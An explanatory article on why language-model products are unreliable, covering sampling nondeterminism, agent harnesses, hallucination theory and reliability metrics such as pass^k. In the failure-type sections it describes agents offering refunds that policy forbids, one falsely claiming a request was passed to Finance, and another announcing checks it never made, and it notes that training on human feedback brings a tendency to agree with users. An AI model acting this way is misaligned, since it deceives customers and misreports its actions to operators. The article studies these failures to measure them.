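# Reliability limits of large language models and the products they allow

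## How language models produce answers, and three ways they fail

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). These models power chat assistants like ChatGPT, and companies also build them into customer-service, programming and search tools. They can do hard tasks but sometimes fail at them. They state falsehoods, go wrong partway through long tasks and break instructions, often in the same confident prose they produce when they are correct.

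The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, finds that many such failures have become less common, but that no combination of methods yet delivers the reliability that critical uses need. Anyone who wants to build a product on a language model therefore needs to know what failure rate is acceptable for that product and whether developers can bring the rate that low. People disagree about whether unreliability is still the main obstacle in late 2026.

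### Predicting the next token

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant how long she has to return a kettle. The model takes in the text so far, including her question and any instructions from the shop, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. This continues until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

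Picking the next token, called sampling, usually involves chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random draw, with a setting called temperature that makes less likely tokens more or less likely to be picked. Suppose the reply so far reads "You can return it within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.90, "14" a probability of 0.07 and "60" a probability of 0.03 (the figures are invented). At temperature 1, the draw uses these probabilities unchanged, so if the shop's real limit is 30 days, about one customer in ten is told the wrong limit. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the probability of "30" rises to 0.993, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.68. At T = 0 the software takes the most likely token.

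Temperature zero ought to give the same text every time, and in practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers asked one model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". (Both are true, so different text need not mean wrong text.)

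The cause is that computers round decimals, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic and affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. Other people's requests therefore slightly change the token probabilities behind one customer's answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this variation negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where rival tokens can have similar probabilities. A single changed token can then alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how, in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to different reasoning and a different result.

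Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new calculations took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26. Repeatable output helps with debugging, but it does little to make answers correct. If the most likely token is the wrong one, a repeatable assistant gives the same wrong answer to every customer who types that question. Customers also phrase the same question in many ways, and each wording is a new input with its own probabilities.

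### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training rather than being written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, whenever the network's output misses the target.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, and it learns to predict how the text continues. In the process it learns grammar, many facts and the usual structure of many kinds of documents. The training text ends at a cutoff date, so pretraining includes nothing written later.

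Later training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers may train it on selected examples. They may also reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those that people don't, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so the reward can depend on whether it is correct.

The model still predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists. The same article warns that training on human feedback brings a tendency to agree with the user, which is a problem at a refund desk, where customers press their case. Because a pretrained model was trained on many returns policies, it can write a convincing one for any shop, including a shop whose actual policy was never in its training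 data.

### Context, tools and the harness

The actual policy has to reach the model through the context window, the stretch of text that a model can process at once. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls a language model a machine for continuing text and says everything it does depends on this window. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so whatever is particular to a case (the shop's rules, the customer's name, what she wrote ten minutes ago) affects the answer only if it is in the window. The window holds a limited amount of text, and long cases fill it.

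On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary code that it calls by writing a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a look-up function followed by an order number. Software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the context. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking several steps and receiving the results. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. Programmers set a workflow's sequence of steps in advance, whereas the model's own output determines an agent's next step.

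The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, checks and limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this scaffolding. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records, when checks run and when work stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists the usual parts, including a verifier, which checks whether the task was completed, and plain code for operations too sensitive to leave to the model. Customers always use the model and harness together, and two products built on the same model can fail at quite different rates.

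An online shop might put a refund assistant on its website. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop of this kind, with databases of customers, products and orders, and fifteen tools, seven of which change the records. The model's instructions include a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In our example, the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days, permits refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and requires the customer to confirm before the assistant changes anything.

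The tools in such a system behave like any other program, so the same call on the same database has the same effect. But the model produces its messages and tool calls by next-token prediction, so it can still send the wrong order number to a faultless refund function. In the test shop, code rejects a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, whatever the model writes, but other rules exist only as sentences in the policy. For example, an agent can file a return without asking the customer to confirm. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may still pass the agent, because the database ends up in the right state.

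### How these faults differ from ordinary bugs

Imagine that the shop handled returns with a web form instead, and that a programmer had typed 3 instead of 30 for the number of days allowed. The form would reject every return from the fourth day on. An engineer could reproduce the fault, correct one line and add a test to catch the same mistake in future. Some software bugs are harder to reproduce because they depend on timing or on a rare combination of events. But the fault is usually in a particular place in the code, and once an engineer repairs it there, it stays fixed.

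The refund assistant has no such line. It may tell ninety-nine customers the correct return period and the hundredth the wrong one, and when the engineer replays the hundredth conversation, the answer may be correct. She can reword the instructions, retrain the model or replace it, but each of those changes also shifts the probabilities behind all the other replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without systematic tests get stuck in a loop where "fixing one failure creates others". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes the main job of a test suite as showing that a new prompt, tool definition or model has not made the agent worse overall. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even the companies that train the models often cannot predict particular failures or show that they won't occur.

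Engineers can measure an assistant's failure rate, as factories do for defective parts. If the assistant fails in one conversation out of a hundred, a shop with 2,000 refund conversations a day will have about twenty failures, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. A failure rate is also better evidence than a demonstration, because one good conversation shows that the assistant can handle a refund but not that it does so reliably.

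### Three ways to fail a customer

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists typical failures of AI agents in customer service: giving incorrect information, violating policies, leaving transactions incomplete and misunderstanding what the customer wants. The refund assistant can fail in all of these ways, and most are cases of false content, failure over a sequence of steps, or failure to follow an instruction.

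**The assistant invents a returns policy.** A customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The shop's policy doesn't cover opened goods, but the assistant replies that opened electronics can be returned within 14 days for a 15 percent restocking fee. Many shops have that rule, but this one doesn't. This is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents other examples, including non-existent reduced-fare policies for bereaved passengers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example that also shows the effect of sampling. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

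**It loses track of the order partway through a long case.** Another customer has three recent orders and wants to return a lamp from one of them. The assistant finds the right order, but then she asks about a late parcel, compares two replacement lamps and changes her mind about the colour. By the time she confirms the return, the context is full of product listings and order records, and the assistant files the return against the wrong order, even though each earlier answer may have been fine. Yao and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a customer wanted a wrong address corrected on all her orders and the agent stopped after checking one. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) records a service agent that announced a look-up or a check in seven consecutive replies and made none, while the customer kept asking about her refund.

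**It issues a refund that its instructions forbid.** *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example from the retail part of a successor to τ-bench. A customer who received two tablets wants to return the more expensive one, at $989.70, and asks for the refund on his credit card, although he paid with a gift card. The policy, which is the same as our shop's, forbids this. The agent looks up the order, which shows the payment method, and still offers to refund $989.70 to his Mastercard. The system in *LedgerAgent* has a layer of code that blocks forbidden changes before they reach the database. A shop without one may pay the refund. The agent's offer is an instruction-following error, which is an output or action that breaks an instruction the model was given and was able to follow.

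### Telling them apart

Real failures seldom fit only one of these types. The offer to refund the Mastercard broke an instruction and also made a false promise. The model that supplied three birthdays had been told to answer only if it knew, so it broke an instruction too. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer. One wrong reply promises the money, which breaks the policy. Another falsely claims that the agent has passed the request to Finance.

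In one task from the same benchmark, an agent must either make a false statement or break an instruction. The operator instructs it never to tell customers that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. The benchmark reasonably counts the false statement as the wrong reply, but a measure that counted only instruction-following errors would score it as a success.

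It helps to check an agent's actions and statements separately. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) does this for service agents, with one audit of their actions and another of their statements about the policy. For the refund assistant, the first audit compares each action with the instructions, and the second compares each statement with the written policy and the order records. The assistant's statement about the restocking fee fails the second audit even if no refund follows.

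Failure over a sequence is harder to establish, because the last wrong step looks like an ordinary mistake. An investigator has to check what was in the context at that step. If the harness had shortened the conversation and dropped the refund rule, the fault lies in how the system handled a long case. If the rule was still there, the investigator can rerun the step with a short, clean context, several times because the output varies. Success in most of those runs suggests that the length of the case caused the failure, while repeated failure suggests a problem with the step itself. Without this check, the failure of the silent agent in *PersonaChatBench* could be misdiagnosed. The agent left out the marker that triggers a tool in one reply after another, so a better memory would not have helped, even though the conversation looks like a long task gone astray.

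## Reliability as distinct from ability

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it is able to do, across repeated runs, changed conditions and rare cases, while ability is whether it can do the task at all. An investigator who reruns a failed step several times learns whether the system can do the step and how often it succeeds, which is part of its reliability. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report one average success rate, but two systems with the same average can behave very differently in use.

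### Scoring repeated attempts

Suppose testers give an agent the same task n times, resetting everything in between, and it succeeds c times. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, c/n, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all of k attempts. Testers usually make more than k attempts, then work out for each task what would happen on average if they drew k of the n at random:

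pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. If an agent solves a task in five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 83%. Any four of the six attempts include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the two measures become 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. Both equal p when k is 1, and the difference between them grows with k.

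Pass@k suits jobs where a test can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs several candidate programs and keeps the one that works. A refund assistant usually gets one attempt per customer, and the next customer with the same problem expects the same treatment. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench to measure this consistency.

### Two agents that both score 80%

A hypothetical shop receives 100 kinds of refund request, all equally common. Agent A handles 80 of them correctly every time and always fails on the other 20. Agent B handles every kind correctly 80% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 80%. Agent A's pass^20 is also 80%, but agent B's is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. Agent B scores higher on pass@20, with almost exactly 100% compared to 80% for agent A.

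Both agents fail about one customer in five, so on an ordinary day the shop would not notice the difference between them. But a few rounds of testing will show which 20 kinds of request agent A gets wrong, and the shop can send those to its staff and let the agent handle the rest alone. Agent B can fail on any kind of request, so somebody would have to check every reply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly argues that, of two equally accurate models, only the one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allows targeted repairs.

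So agent A is usually easier to build a product on, if the shop can recognise the difficult requests before the agent acts. If A's failures depend on an unnoticed quirk of wording, they will surprise the shop as much as B's do. Agent B is the better choice when a quick check can tell a good result from a bad one, because the shop can then try again.

### Four dimensions

Repeating a task measures only one part of reliability. In *New Paper* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a broader profile with four dimensions, which they divided into twelve metrics. They took the dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

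**Consistency** is getting the same result under the same conditions. For outcomes on a task, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.36. Other metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it uses across runs.

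**Robustness** is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change. To test it, the researchers make tools fail, reorder or rename the data that tools return, and reword the instructions. They then divide the agent's accuracy under each change by its normal accuracy.

**Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence is informative about its success. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right. Discrimination is the probability that a successful run received higher confidence than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A third metric, the Brier score, combines the two by squaring the difference between confidence and outcome.

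**Safety** here means only how often the agent breaks a rule, such as one requiring it to check a caller's identity, and how much harm results. The researchers keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

They first tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 18 months. One set of tasks came from τ-bench, and the other was 165 questions from GAIA, a larger benchmark that requires an assistant to browse the web and work with files. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and asked agents after they finished how confident they were.

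Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially over 18 months, while reliability improved only modestly. Most agents handled tool failures but did worse when the same request was reworded. On one of the two benchmarks, most models were no better than chance at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. Reported outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%, but an error in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero.

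The group has since corrected the formula and added newer models. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now lists 15 agents, with outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87, accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Discrimination remains poor, at 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has one of the two lowest discrimination scores. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

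### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Five attempts per task give only a rough picture of how failures are distributed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each task twenty times. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses: an online retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The set-up resembles τ-bench's, with a simulated customer or employee and a written policy.

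After each attempt, code compares the database with the correct final state. The agent may reach that state in any way, but the attempt fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 tasks, a language model also reviews the agent's last message, for example to check that it didn't reveal confidential information. In the other 477, an agent can pass while telling the customer something false, so the scores measure actions much better than statements.

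Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1 of the 18 models, at 66.50%, and its pass^20 was 47.53%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had a pass@1 of 57.37% and a pass^20 of 17.60%.

These drops are large, but much smaller than independent failures would produce. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would pass all twenty attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, or fewer than one of the 507. It passed all twenty on 241. Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, as the full counts show.

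| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Tasks passed in some | Tasks passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 come close to the two imaginary agents. Their pass@1 scores are within a point of each other. GPT-6 Astra got the same result on every attempt at three quarters of the tasks, whereas Kimi-K3 had mixed results on four fifths of them. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, against 71% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, so those tasks were possible.

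(Kimi-K3's 17.60% is an estimate. Li and colleagues raise each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.36 of a pass. The exact share is 68 out of 507, or 13.4%.)

The researchers sorted the failed attempts into four types. These are the average shares across 14 models:

- In 79.9%, a tool returned an error, a precondition was not met or a look-up found nothing, and the agent did not recover.
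- In 10.3%, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state.
- In 7.0%, the agent ended with the customer's request unresolved, or without a confirmation it needed.
- In 2.9%, the agent gathered the information and never made the required change.

Tool trouble, the first type, makes up 96% to 97% of failures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In one such case, an employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for permission to make changes. Under the policy, the agent had to treat this as a new access request. It called the tool that grants access, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access, and the agent never recovered. These shares may be too high, because the sorting program checks for tool trouble first and assigns each failure the first type that fits. For example, an attempt with a failed look-up and then a wrong refund counts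 as tool trouble.

Failed attempts often look finished. In 81% of 79,853 failures by 12 models, the agent called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 43%, the check found an extra change that nobody wanted. A shop that only read the closing messages or counted completed conversations would miss most of these failures.

Other repeat-run studies find unstable results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail from run to run. They also cite Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who found that pass@1 on a benchmark of real software repairs varied by up to 6 points depending on the run. A model's lead of two or three points on a single run may therefore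 be due to chance.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Business tasks are long, and an agent can fail at many points. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools or conversation, on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 questions, each with three close variants. Eighteen models each answered all 544 six times.

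The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which is sixteen correct answers. On that measure, the same five averaged 86%.

Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a small error rate compounds when sixteen answers all have to be right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same version correctly four times, so repeating a version almost never changed the result. Its score fell to 92.4% when it had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. Independent errors at its single-try rate would have given about 70%. Like agent A, GPT-6.2 Astra gets a few questions wrong repeatedly. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from versions that a model failed every time, and half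 from versions that it sometimes got right.

The failures are hard to predict from the type of question. A model that fails one version usually answers the other three correctly, so it has the skill in general but some detail causes it to fail. Models often fail on the same version. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, and hardly any failed the other three. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning time helped a great deal with text but very little with images.

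These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. Individual human raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right and did not attempt the variants. A person who made independent errors at that rate would get all four versions of a question right only about 68% of the time, even with only one try at each.

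### Does reliability lag behind ability?

The claim from Princeton is that agents have become much more able without becoming much more reliable. Several objections bear on it.

Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. It found better accuracy and calibration on the clean tasks than on the faulty set, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. This makes sense because a consistent agent fails a task with a wrong answer key every time, which lowers pass@1 and pass^k together. A wrong key cannot explain why an agent passes a task on one run and fails it on another, though ambiguity in the task might.

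GAIA had a different flaw. Agents could find the answers on public websites or in a file that the test software left accessible. The group has since closed these routes. Leaked answers would have made agents look more able than they were and so exaggerated the gap.

In Thinkingbox, a small OpenAI model plays every customer. These simulated customers stay cooperative and never change their minds, which probably makes the agents look better than they would in a real shop. But their wording varies between attempts, and they sometimes make things up. Two language models flagged 6.3% of their messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, and two people who reviewed 60 of the flagged messages agreed with about half of the flags.

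Small faults like these matter a lot over twenty attempts. If the simulated customer ruined one attempt in fifty, a perfect agent would pass all twenty on only 67% of tasks. The fault also affects some models more than others: in samples of 1,000 conversations per model, GPT-5.4's had 53 flagged messages and Claude Opus 5's had 9. The simulated customer may therefore cause some of GPT-5.4's apparent inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* has no simulated customer, and models still lose points there when they have to repeat themselves.

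The Princeton group designed its reliability metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, but the overall score still depends partly on accuracy. A third of the score is predictability, measured by the Brier score. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so solving more tasks is enough to make it look more reliable.

Other features of the score have the opposite effect, making the line for reliability look flatter than the line for accuracy on the same chart. Robustness, which makes up another third of the score, is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so it has little room to rise. Even the lowest-ranked agent, which solves only 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.69 for reliability. It is fairer to compare how far each measure falls short of a perfect score. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the share of failed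 tasks falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, while the shortfall in reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still improves less than accuracy on this comparison, but the difference is much smaller than the chart suggests.

Consistency also has to be high once accuracy is high enough. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can range from 0.36 (agent B) to 1 (agent A), but at 99% it must be at least 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that very high accuracy would make the distinction unimportant, but they say unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents are on track to reach that level, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

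The most serious objection is that newer models have replaced the ones tested. The Princeton results stop at models from mid-2026, and the newer evidence looks different. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks in all twenty attempts, compared with 128 for the older GPT-5.4, even though Astra's pass@1 was seven points lower. Claude Opus 5 passed 241, compared with 102 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

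*Humanity's First Exam* includes still newer models. The simplest sign of run-to-run variation in its results is the gap between a model's score for getting a question right once and its score for getting the same question right four times. That gap fell from 1.9 points for GPT-6 Astra to 0.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 5.0 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 1.9 for Claude Fable 5.2.

So the best models of late 2026 have narrowed the gap in consistency, and the general claim that reliability has barely moved no longer holds for them. The improvement depends on how a company runs the model. At low reasoning effort, which is cheaper, GPT-6.2 Astra's difference grows to 4.2 points, larger than the older GPT-6 Astra's 2.3 at the same setting. A model can also be consistent by failing the same tasks every time, as GPT-6 Astra did on 147 of the 507 business tasks. A company could plan around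 those failures only if it knew which requests would cause them. An agent's own confidence could help identify them, but Princeton has not yet published discrimination scores for the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models.

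## Hallucination: why training on text produces false statements

A hallucination must be plausible and presented as fact, so gibberish and short stories do not count. The definition does not specify a cause, and false statements have several causes.

Suppose the customer with the kettle gets the wrong return date from the shop's assistant. If the assistant had the right return limit and purchase date but added them up wrongly, it made a reasoning slip. If it gave the limit that applied before the shop changed its policy, the fact was outdated. If a website in the training data had the limit wrong, the model copied a falsehood. If the assistant had the right limit in its context but gave another to mislead her, perhaps because it had instructions to discourage returns, it lied. The hardest case to explain is when the limit appeared nowhere in the training data or the context, and the model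 made one up.

Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Kalai and colleagues count some slips as hallucinations, even when the information needed is in the question. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, also include outdated and copied falsehoods. They estimate that 2% to 3% of claims in common web scrapes are demonstrably false, and report that more than half of the facts in fast-changing fields can go out of date within six months.

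Asking a model the same question several times gives a clue to why its answer is false. An invented detail often changes between attempts, as Kalai's birthday did, while a copied or outdated fact tends to stay the same. This test is not conclusive, because a model can also repeat the same invention.

### Turning writing into judging

Models can copy errors from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on flawless text would still invent facts. They published the argument as a preprint in September 2025, and a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

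In the argument, every plausible text that a model might write belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is assumed to contain no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents at random. But pretraining aims to make models good at predicting new text, and such a model would be poor at it. So the argument has to show that a model which predicts text well will also make errors.

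To do this, Kalai and colleagues turn generation into a yes-or-no question: is this response valid? They imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. Instead, a simple rule reads one off its probabilities. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the rule accepts the text as valid, and otherwise it rejects it. The share of items that the rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 connects the two rates:

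err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes the rule can make. The rule accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there.

The rule rejects a valid text when the model gives it a probability no higher than the threshold, 1/|E|. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share m of the training text, and therefore m/2 of the test. A model that matches the training text gives a total probability of about m to all texts, valid or not, that don't exceed the threshold. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| and the rest goes to errors.

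A single birthday illustrates this, if we ignore "I don't know" as a possible answer. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The theorem then implies that the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

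The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with dates. For a true-or-false question it equals 1, and the theorem gives no useful bound. (Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.)

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense, as the difference between the share of training texts above the threshold and the share of generated texts above it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose average forecast, on days when she puts the chance of rain above some level, should match how often it rains. This is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it.

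Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were large, training could still improve the model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by one factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this account. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

### Facts that appear only once

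The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" in sentences it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help a model predict the next one. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare this to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to predict.

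To analyse such facts, they assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. If a question's answer never appears in training, the training data gives no information about it, so no rule can do better than a coin toss at telling the right answer from a wrong one. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the share of questions whose answers are missing from training.

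Nobody can count missing answers directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them from the items that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher's notebook lists 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird is a species new to the notebook is about 20%. Similarly, if a hypothetical 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

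Theorem 3 gives the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, if sr is 20%, δ is zero and N is a billion, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the bound is about 19%. If N is a million, the third term alone subtracts 12 percentage points.

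A model need not be wrong about the facts that appear only once in its training data. The number of such facts only indicates how many others never appear. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes a procedure whose error rate is very close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data, including those that appear once. For other questions, it answers "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. So adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a model that matches the text still guesses the rest of the time.

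National capitals appear in training data many times. Almost none appear only once, so the lower bound on the error rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Models are also unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they are more likely to misstate the birthday of someone mentioned only in a single obituary.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text does not easily explain why models have often invented book and article references. Few references should appear only once, because authors list their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers. Kalai and colleagues point out that the once-seen share gives only a lower bound on hallucination, so a low share does not guarantee accuracy. They add that a model can also err because it represents a subject badly, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

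### Testing the bound on films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, each on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

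They then trained four small language models further on made-up biographies, again finding fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. They also miscalibrated models on purpose. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The repetition concentrated probability on biographies the model had learned well, so the model generated fewer doubtful ones. But in two models from the GPT-2 family, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%.

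These results support the direction of the relationship that the theory predicts, but they do not provide a formula for real products, because Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data. All the models were tiny by current standards. The work was also not fully independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed it for the journal.

### From the pretrained model to the finished product

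Theorem 1 holds for any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small, and only pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ. Customers use models that have had further training. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, and because training text seldom contains that reply, its δ is close to one and the bound falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a finished model ought to be badly calibrated in this sense. It can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, with stated confidence that matches how often it is right.

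Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined an earlier version of the theory, defining innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. Under their assumptions, a model that innovates hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and adding training data is not enough to change this. A miscalibrated model avoids hallucination only if it shifts towards statements it has seen in training, as happened with the repeated biographies.

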